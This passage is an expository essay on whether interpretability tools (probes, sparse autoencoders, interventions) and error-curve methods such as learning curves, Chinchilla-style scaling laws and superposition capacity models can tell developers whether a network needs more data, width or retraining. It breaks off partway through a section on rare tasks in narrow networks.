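# Whether feature-level explanations can show how to improve a neural network

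## What a feature-level explanation says and what acting on it requires

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "sofa". Its layers do this by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, one after another. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "dog's face" or "asks for advice on theft". A feature-level explanation describes how the network's behaviour depends on the features it represents and uses. Such explanations come from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies why trained models behave as they do. Auditors and users want these explanations as grounds for trusting a model, while a developer may want advice on what to change.

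Many image classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and they recognise household objects less well in African homes than in European ones. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 vision models on Dollar Street and GeoDE, two collections of photographs from households around the world. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between regions averaged 14.5 percentage points for ResNets, an older family of networks, and was 17.0 points for the best model in the newer CLIP family, which learns from captioned web images. A developer who can afford either a larger network or more photographs, but not both, has to decide which would do more to narrow this gap.

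Across those 98 models, neither larger networks nor larger training sets narrowed the gap, though the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. Richards and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of one ImageNet-trained network on photographs from Dollar Street. Accuracy on other Dollar Street photographs rose from 23.5% to 76.8%. Some of that gain probably came from learning Dollar Street's labels and style of picture, so GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, is the fairer test. On GeoDE, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the regional gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

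Adding more data does help a little. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained the same design on 1, 10 and 100 billion distinct image-text pairs, with equal computing in each run. The error rate on Dollar Street fell from 50.0% to 48.6% to 47.4%. More photographs can therefore help a lot or very little, depending on which photographs are added and which part of the network learns from them. Since retraining only the last layer worked, the frozen layers must already have computed much of what was needed to tell the objects apart, and the old last layer made poor use of it. Someone who could read the network's features might have seen this before paying for a larger network.

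### The tools for reading features

In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input. For example, the feature "mentions a dog" might be 1 for sentences that mention a dog and 0 for the rest. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is roughly the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. This assumption holds for only some features, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of "feature".

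An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or one internal feature, contributed to one output. For example, the patch of a photograph that shows an armrest might receive most of the credit for the answer "sofa". Many attribution methods rely on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the part or feature changes slightly. Gradients give only a first-order approximation of the real contribution. Some methods are worse. Sharkey and colleagues cite tests in which the attributions did not depend on the model at all.

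A probe is a small model trained to predict a named property from a network's activations. A developer could label a thousand photographs "woven fabric" or "no woven fabric" and train a probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the activations, but the network may not use it, because a probe will pick up anything in the activations that correlates with the label.

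Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties in advance. It is a second, small network that rewrites the activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. In a common form, the encoder computes a list of strengths $z$, longer than $h$ itself, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

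ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is one direction. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise the loss

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a given direction most strongly. If these are forty photographs of wickerwork, for example, the researcher records "wicker" as a candidate feature. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing GPT-4's own activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions reduced the language model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute.

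The remaining tool is intervention, which means changing a feature inside the network and measuring how the output changes. For example, one can run a language model on "the capital of France is", swap in activations saved from "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, those activations carry the information that decides the answer. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top needs an intervention that changes behaviour in the stated way, and one at the very top must predict behaviour it was not fitted to.

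### Four readings and the remedies they suggest

Applied to a network that performs badly, these tools tend to yield one of four readings.

| Reading | In the household-objects case | Candidate remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A needed feature is absent | Nothing in the activations distinguishes a wicker sofa from a basket | Collect photographs that contain the feature; enlarge the network; train for longer |
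| The feature is present but blurred by others | A "wicker" direction exists but also responds to thatch and netting | Widen the layer; change the architecture; read the feature out in a better way |
| The feature is present but unused | A probe finds "wicker sofa", yet changing it leaves the answer as it was | Retrain the last layer; change the training objective; edit the weights |
| The network uses the wrong feature | The answer "sofa" depends on smooth upholstery | Remove misleading photographs; add counterexamples; suppress the feature |

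Each row lists several remedies, and they differ greatly in cost. The reading itself is often less certain than it looks, too.

If an SAE has no direction for some property, the network may lack that feature, but Sharkey and colleagues list other possible explanations: the SAE may have been trained on too narrow a set of inputs, its set of directions may be too small, or the network may divide up the subject differently from the researcher. A failed probe is also inconclusive. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where two rarely active features share a single dimension, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. A linear probe can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are, but a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. A developer who trusted the linear probe would collect photographs to teach the network a feature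 it already had.

Correctly finding that a network lacks a feature doesn't show whether to add data, enlarge the network or train for longer. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) offers a rule for part of this choice. Its method scores each input variable by how strongly it moves the output, how curved its effect is, and how much its effect depends on other variables. If the curvature and interaction scores stay flat during training, the paper recommends more depth or width. On synthetic loan data, a small network explained 25% of the variance in the target and a large one explained 99%. However, the interaction scores of the two variables that mattered also stayed near zero in the large network for the first 60 passes through the data, then rose sharply. Someone who checked those scores at pass 50 might have enlarged the network when it only needed more training.

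Blurring occurs when feature directions overlap, as they must once a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (called superposition). Reading along one direction then picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Adding width is the natural remedy, but in the two-feature case above a better decoder also fixed it with no extra width.

The claim that a network contains a feature but doesn't use it requires both a probe that finds the feature and an intervention on the feature that has no effect. Either result can mislead, because the probe may have detected a correlate of the feature instead, and the intervention may have missed the activations that matter.

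*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses translation into Spanish to illustrate a further ambiguity in the wrong-feature reading. "The doctor lost a stethoscope" does not specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish translation must. Suppose a neuron drives the choice of the masculine *el*, and suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. If the neuron means "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, and a developer may want to repair it. If the neuron means "male", its influence on *el* is ordinary grammar. More data like the training data cannot distinguish these meanings. Doing so requires sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that an interpretation be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone relies on it for a repair.

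Some faults do not show up in any of the four readings. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), annotators reviewed about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs and disputed the object label on 18.1% of them. Where the label is wrong, the network's features may be sound.

### From a reading to a gain

A recommendation drawn from a feature-level explanation succeeds only if four things hold together:

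1. The reading is true of the network.
2. It names the cause of the poor performance, rather than something that accompanies it.
3. The remedy acts on that cause.
4. Performance rises by more than it does under a matched control, in which the same effort goes into a remedy chosen without the explanation.

The same study by Gustafson and colleagues shows how a plausible case can be supported on some of these points but not on others. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical examples of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from sixteen factors such as pose, lighting and texture. They marked texture on 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. In the low-income group, texture was the factor most strongly associated with CLIP's mistakes. This suggested using an existing ResNet whose training discourages reliance on texture. It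 scored 4.1 points higher than an ordinary ResNet on the low-income photographs marked for texture, and 0.8 points higher overall.

The gain was largest roughly where we would expect if the diagnosis were right, which is some evidence for it. But the factor labels describe the photographs, not anything inside the network, so the claim that the network relies on texture is still an inference from its errors. The overall effect is also modest, since a gain of 4.1 points on a tenth of the low-income photographs adds about 0.4 points for that group as a whole.

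Richards and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later compared a texture-debiased ResNet with four others that used general-purpose robustness techniques. Texture debiasing left the largest gap of the five between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street, 16.2 points compared with 15.2 for the untreated network. AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image and does not specifically target texture, reduced the gap to 14.2. This does not refute the earlier study, which measured accuracy on marked photographs rather than a regional gap. But for closing the regional gap, the comparison is close to a matched control, and the remedy based on the diagnosis did worse than the general-purpose techniques.

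Retraining the last layer, by contrast, produced a large gain that carried over to a second dataset. But the idea did not come from examining features, and the retrained network was compared only with the original. Retraining the last layer on the same number of photographs from European homes alone would have shown how much of the gain came from representative photographs and how much from retraining on any snapshots of household objects.

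In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by this kind of use. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They place work along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. To show how often work falls short, they report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Counting papers that only one reviewer flagged raises this figure, but the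 share in interpretability research at large may well be higher, because these papers were submitted to a workshop on that very theme.

Orgad and colleagues also ask that interpretability methods be judged against ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, whereas much of the field compares them only with one another. This matters because a work can satisfy their definition and still fail the fourth condition above. In a second experiment, on invented loan data, Najafi and colleagues used their scores to pick two new columns for a simple linear model, the square of one variable and the product of two others. Adding them raised the variance explained from 0.9% to 69.7%. The advice was exact and they tested it, but the four variables they list have only ten squares and pairwise products, so an analyst could have added all ten without any diagnosis.

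## What error curves reveal about data and capacity

Developers can estimate how more data or capacity would affect a network's error without examining its features. They train the network several times, on different amounts of data or at different sizes, and measure how the error changes. Developers of large language models already plan their budgets this way. Examining features is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to better advice than these error curves do, or to a different kind of advice.

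### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of some resource used to train it. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds. An observation curve varies the number of training examples. An iteration curve keeps the examples fixed and varies how long the model trains on them, which shows how much the model can learn from them.

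To draw an observation curve for the household-objects classifier, a developer would train it on 10%, 20% and 50% of the available photographs, measure the error each time on photographs kept aside, and fit a smooth function through the points. The usual choice is a power law:

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $a$ sets how much error more data can remove, $b$ sets how fast the error falls, and $c$ is the level it approaches with unlimited data. If the curve is still falling steeply, more photographs are worth collecting. If it has nearly reached $c$, and $c$ is higher than the developer can accept, more photographs of the same kind won't lower the error enough.

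Estimating how much data to collect is harder than predicting accuracy. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, asked how many ImageNet images a classifier needs to reach 67% accuracy. The true answer was 900,000. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. The extrapolated accuracies were off by only 1% to 6%, but the estimates of how many images to collect were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The curve is so flat there that a small error in accuracy produces a large error in the number of images. They advise collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each.

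Some learning curves do not fall steadily. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) computed learning curves for a range of standard algorithms on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that more data made the error worse at some point or that returns failed to diminish smoothly. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, the share was 27.9%. The datasets were tables, mostly small by the standards of image or language models, so the rate may be quite different for those models. But Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the wider literature and also concluded that no single function fits all learning curves.

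### The scaling formula

Language-model developers vary the size of the network along with the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

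$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

- $L_0$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, however well the model is trained.
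- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens, for a finite number of steps. The models saw most tokens about once, so the formula does not separate more data from longer training.

The reducible loss is the sum of the last two terms. Doubling $N$ multiplies the first of them by $2^{-\alpha}$, and doubling $D$ multiplies the second by $2^{-\beta}$.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants $L_0 = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found less rounded values in the original paper's source file ($L_0 = 1.6934$, $\alpha = 0.3392$, $\beta = 0.2849$) and showed that rounding $\beta$ alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also found that the original fitting routine had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. They refitted the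 curve to 240 data points reconstructed from a published figure and got $L_0 = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the original fit gives a size term of $406.4 / (10^9)^{0.3392} = 0.360$ and a data term of $410.7 / (2 \times 10^{10})^{0.2849} = 0.477$. The same calculation with the re-estimated constants gives the second column.

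| Nats per token | Original fit, unrounded | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.360 | 0.357 |
| Data term | 0.477 | 0.356 |
| Total loss | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Gain from doubling parameters | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| Gain from doubling tokens | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so doubling either one takes about the same amount of compute. With the original constants, doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters. With the re-estimated constants, the two gains are nearly equal, and changing either exponent by one standard error (0.02), with the term itself held fixed, would shift the gain by 0.004, which is more than the difference between them. The two fits also give almost exactly the same total loss, but their estimates of how much of it is due to a shortage of data differ by a quarter,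 so a formula can predict the error well without reliably identifying its cause.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from error curves that Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, was too large for its data. They tested this by using about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

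This comparison is close to a matched control because compute was equal, but Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and stored its weights at higher precision during training, and those changes helped in a separate test on a small model. A smaller comparison is better controlled. For one compute budget, an earlier scaling law recommended 4.68 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues' first method recommended 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model did better.

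This work's recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants lead to the same ratio, whereas the original constants imply about 70 at Chinchilla's scale. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

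### Loss that more data cannot remove

The formula also provides a way to ask whether a small model merely needs more data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, compare a small model of size $N_s$ with a large one of size $N_l$. Write $L_C(N)$ for the loss of a model of size $N$ trained with the best amount of data for its compute budget, and $L_\infty(N)$ for its loss with unlimited data. The small model's shortfall is *learnable via data scaling* if

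$$L_C(N_s) > L_C(N_l) \quad\text{but}\quad L_\infty(N_s) < L_C(N_l).$$

Sometimes the small model is behind now but would catch up with enough data. The shortfall is instead *learnable via model scaling* if even unlimited data would leave the small model behind, that is, if $L_\infty(N_s) - L_C(N_l) > \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$.

Huang and colleagues argue that the second case must occur, but the exponents they print for the formula, $\alpha \approx 0.46$ and $\beta \approx 0.51$, are not the loss exponents of either fit above. They look like figures from a different table in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which shows how fast the best model size and token count grow with compute. One of that paper's three methods gives 0.46 for size and another gives 0.51 for tokens. With the original $A$ and $B$, these exponents would shrink the reducible terms in the worked example to 0.029 and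 0.002, so a 1-billion-parameter model would gain almost nothing from growing.

The mix-up affects one step of the argument. Huang and colleagues take $L_\infty$ to fall faster with $N$ than $L_C$ does, with exponents of 0.46 and 0.34. Under the formula, the two fall at the same rate. At the best split of compute, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the reducible part of $L_C(N)$ is $(1 + \alpha/\beta)\,A/N^{\alpha}$, while that of $L_\infty(N)$ is $A/N^{\alpha}$. The conclusion survives all the same, because a large enough model will still beat the small model's limit. The size ratio has to exceed

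$$\frac{N_l}{N_s} = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

which is about 6.8 with the re-estimated constants and about 10 with the original ones.

With the re-estimated constants, the 1-billion-parameter model would need about 400 billion tokens and twice the compute to match a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 65 billion tokens. It could not match a 10-billion-parameter model trained on its best amount of data, about 200 billion tokens. Its loss would stay at least 0.04 nats higher, however much data it was trained on.

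"Forever" is a long extrapolation from runs of at most 500 billion tokens, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that power laws need not hold in the limit. The formula is also least reliable when model size and data are far out of balance. It adds a size term to a data term, so it predicts the same benefit from extra data for a small model as for a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on two grids of training runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, fitted along with the other constants. This cut the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. Under this version, a small model still has a minimum loss that more data cannot lower, so the distinction between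 the two kinds of shortfall stands, but the ratio of 6.8 is at most a rough guide.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System (2026)* also reports that the original formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens.

### Bias, variance and noise

Total loss can hide the problem a developer cares about, such as the regional gap in recognising household objects. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply an old statistical decomposition to the error of each group separately. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a model on each. For squared error, the average of their predictions is the main prediction, and the group's error splits into three parts:

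- Bias is the gap between the main prediction and the best possible prediction from the variables measured.
- Variance is the scatter of the individual models' predictions around the main one.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

$$\Gamma = \left|\,(\text{noise}_0 - \text{noise}_1) + (\text{bias}_0 - \text{bias}_1) + (\text{variance}_0 - \text{variance}_1)\,\right|.$$

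If the groups differ in bias, the remedy is a different or more flexible model. If they differ in variance, the remedy is more training examples, especially from the group with the larger error. If they differ in noise, the remedy is to measure more variables about each case, since no model can reduce the noise using the existing ones. Bias, variance and noise correspond loosely to the size term, the data term and $L_0$ in the scaling formula.

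In one case, Chen and colleagues studied a model that predicts a book's star rating from the text of a review. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. When they enlarged the training set without changing its mix, both errors fell but the gap remained. The power laws they fitted to the two groups levelled off at nearly the same value, 0.0013 and 0.0011. They therefore attributed the gap to bias and variance, and expected that collecting more reviews of women's books would close it.

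To test the remedy, Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error for women's books dropped far below the error for men's. This supports the remedy, and the run with an unchanged mix serves as a rough control. But they balanced the data by leaving out most of the reviews of men's books, so the test does not show what newly collected reviews would add to the full dataset. The estimated floors are also hard to believe, because a floor of 0.001 would mean that, with enough reviews, a model could predict almost every rating from the text alone. Chen and colleagues warn that such floors are difficult to estimate from realistic sample sizes, and that bias and noise are hard to separate in general.

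In another case, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12.3% to 30.2% across five ethnic groups, but here the curves suggested that more notes would probably not help. Chen and colleagues proposed adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories, but did not test this.

### Which examples and which part of the network

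All of these methods treat data as a quantity, so the formula's $D$ is the same for a billion tokens of chemistry as for a billion tokens of advertising. *Scaling Laws Revisited (2025)* adds a number for data quality, which improves the formula but does not identify particular examples.

A developer can learn more by drawing a separate error curve for each part of the data. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) does this for subsets called slices, such as customers in one region, and then calculates how many new examples to buy for each slice within a budget. With household photographs, the slices could be regions, and a steep curve for African homes would be a good reason to collect more photographs there. But the user has to choose the slices, and the method works best if any new example in a slice helps about as much as any other. If the network struggles with wicker furniture, a curve for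 each region will not reveal it, and someone would first have to suspect wicker and sort the photographs by it.

The parameter count $N$ has the same limitation. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 language models of different shapes. One with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. That gap is larger than the 0.077 nats gained by doubling the whole model in the worked example. By the re-estimated formula, the difference in parameters accounts for only about 0.005 nats, so nearly all of the gap must come from something $N$ doesn't measure, most likely the shape of the network.

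Fahim and Karim conclude that width should grow faster than depth, and that past a certain depth extra layers do harm. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar (2026)* finds instead that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. Both papers treat depth and width separately, but a curve over either still describes the whole network. Richards and colleagues got a large gain by retraining only the last layer, without changing $N$.

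## Signs inside a network that it needs more capacity

An error curve can show that a larger network would do better, but not what the smaller one lacks. Three things inside a network may look like signs of too little capacity: neurons that respond to unrelated things, feature directions that overlap, and missing features. The first two are poor evidence, and missing features are better evidence, although changing the training data can sometimes restore them too.

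### Superposition and interference

Suppose a layer is $m$ neurons wide and represents $n$ features. Feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ and, on a given input, a value $f_i$. The activation vector is then

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i .$$

When $n$ exceeds $m$, some directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues count overlapping features as in superposition only if a decoder can still recover their values to within a chosen tolerance.

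For directions of length 1, reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. If the directions for "wicker" and "thatch" have an overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ of 0.5, a photograph of a thatched roof with a thatch value of 1 and no wicker gives a wicker reading of 0.5.

A network can tolerate this if the overlapping features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. When one feature is active with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative readings and recovers the features exactly. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

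For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$, which is close to $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. In a layer of 1,024 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about 1/32. These small overlaps add up when many features are active. With $k$ features active at once, the interference is around $\sqrt{k/m}$, or 0.22 for 50 active features in that layer. Widening the layer or having fewer features active at a time reduces the interference.

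A neuron that responds to several unrelated features (a polysemantic neuron) is only weak evidence of crowding. Shi and colleagues explain that two features whose directions are at right angles don't interfere with each other, but if each direction lies halfway between two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments in which random starting weights placed several features on the same neuron, and training left them there. Extra width would not have helped, because these networks were already wide enough to give every feature its own dimension.

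### How features share dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a layer each feature takes up. The capacity of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, a full dimension to itself. Two directions of length 1 with an overlap of 0.5 have a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$ each. The three directions 120 degrees apart have $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$ each, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions. In the two-feature case it is only 1.6, so in a plane those two features interfere more than they have to.

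Scherlis and colleagues then worked out how a network should divide up its dimensions. In general, training should give a feature more capacity until the next bit of capacity would reduce the loss more if it went to another feature. They solved this exactly for a small network that has to output $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its importance. The best allocation is

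$$C_i = \frac{(\kappa - 1)\,v_i/t - 2}{\kappa - 3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $t$ is a threshold that falls as the network gets wider, and $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is active on one input in eleven, always with the same magnitude, has a kurtosis of 11. In that case, any feature with an importance above $t$ gets a full dimension, one at $0.6t$ gets half a dimension, and those below $0.2t$ get nothing. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, sharing never pays, and each feature gets a full dimension or none.

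Giving a feature low capacity is therefore often just the best use of limited room. The total capacity does not show whether a network needs more dimensions either, because a network that uses its dimensions efficiently has a total of $m$ whether or not it would benefit from more. In this model, the equations imply that a little extra capacity lowers the loss at a rate of $2t^2$ per dimension, so the benefit depends on $t$. To find $t$, a developer would have to know how important the squeezed and missing features are, which the directions alone do not show. Shi and colleagues add that $C_i$ is purely geometric, so it does not show how accurately a decoder can recover the feature or whether the network uses it.

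### Overlap and loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested how overlap affects loss. Their toy model takes in a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it to $m$ numbers and tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and the loss is the squared error. The largest runs had 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and widths from 8 to 1,024.

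Weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights, controlled how much the features overlapped. With ordinary weight decay, the model kept about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, which the paper calls weak superposition. With negative weight decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, the model kept all the features with overlap between them, which is strong superposition.

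Under weak superposition, the loss came almost entirely from the dropped features, so how fast it fell with width $m$ depended on how common those features were. Under strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to $1/m$, with fitted exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. This is the scaling expected from the geometry if the loss comes from squared overlaps. When a few features are far more common than the rest, the loss falls faster than $1/m$.

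At equal width, the models with stronger superposition had lower loss. So overlap between feature directions is not by itself a sign of a fault, and a developer who forced them apart could make the network worse by reducing the number of features it represents. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition in language models so that smaller models could match larger ones.

They then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took the directions from the language-model head, the final matrix, which has one row per token. Every token had a row of non-zero length, even though there are many more tokens than dimensions, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They fitted the models' losses with

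$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_{\text{other}},$$

where $L_{\text{other}}$ is a separate constant for each family and test dataset. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04.

With this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on width. But in the Chinchilla family, wider models are also deeper, so the parameter count grows as about $m^{2.52}$, and doubling the width means nearly six times as many parameters.

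Shi and colleagues caution that the match between the two exponents does not identify the mechanism. The measurements cover only the language-model head, not the layers where most of the computation happens. Other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory that gives $1/m$ without superposition, by averaging over many parameters that do the same job with independent noise. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. Depth also complicates the result because it grows with width in these model families. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) separates the effects of depth and width in the Pythia models and finds results consistent with $1/m$, but describes its evidence on width as less conclusive than its evidence on training time because the models span a limited range of sizes.

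A better test would change the interference in a language model without changing its width and check whether the loss moves by the predicted amount.

### Features that a narrow network drops

In a follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied when the toy model drops features even though all of them are equally common and equally important. They used 10,000 features, with 50 active at a time on average. Narrow models still split the features into one group with directions of substantial length and another with directions of almost zero length, which the models had in effect dropped. The dropped group shrank as the width grew, and disappeared at a critical width.

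Models both narrower and wider than the critical width represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition was present in all of them. Dropped features were the sign that a model was too narrow. When some features were more common than others, the models tended to drop the rarest.

The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount of loss, however wide the model is. Keeping it adds interference, which costs less as the model widens. The two costs are about equal at

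$$m^{*} \sim \bar{E}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of active features and the formula leaves out a constant factor. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the right-hand side is 265. Doubling the total number of features raises it by only 13%, to 300, but doubling the number active at once raises it by 74%, to 461. If something similar holds for image networks, cluttered photographs would call for more width than a longer list of objects would.

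Below the critical width, the loss falls only slowly as the model gets wider, while well above it the loss falls as $1/m$. A slightly wider network may therefore learn some of the missing features but barely reduce its loss, so an error curve over a narrow range of widths could make extra width look useless.

The width a layer needs also depends on the standard of accuracy. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the width required for threshold units to compute "both of these features are active" for every pair of features. When $k$ of $n$ features are active and $k$ is much smaller than $n$, this width ranges from $2k \ln n$ to $16k \ln n$. The low figure applies if every output must be correct with high probability. Making the average number of errors vanish takes twice as much width, because a rare bad input can cause many errors at once.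 The remaining factor of four depends on where the units' thresholds are set, so a developer could sometimes adjust how later units read a layer instead of widening it.

Dropped features are harder to use as a sign of insufficient capacity in a real network than in a toy model, where the full list of features is known. A dropped feature leaves no direction to find, so researchers have to suspect it is missing and test for it. They still have to do this with SAEs, whose features are not fully reliable.

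### Rare tasks in a narrow network

Huang and colleagues defined what a small model can learn from more data and what only a larger model can learn. They also studied which features a small model loses. They trained a network on a mixture of tasks. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples and depends on several features. The strength $\lambda_{k,j}$ of feature $j$ is the error on task $k$ caused by the network lacking that feature. All tasks share one layer of width $m$, and each has its own decoder. The network is linear and the features of different tasks are unrelated, so the layer holds at most $m$ features, without superposition.

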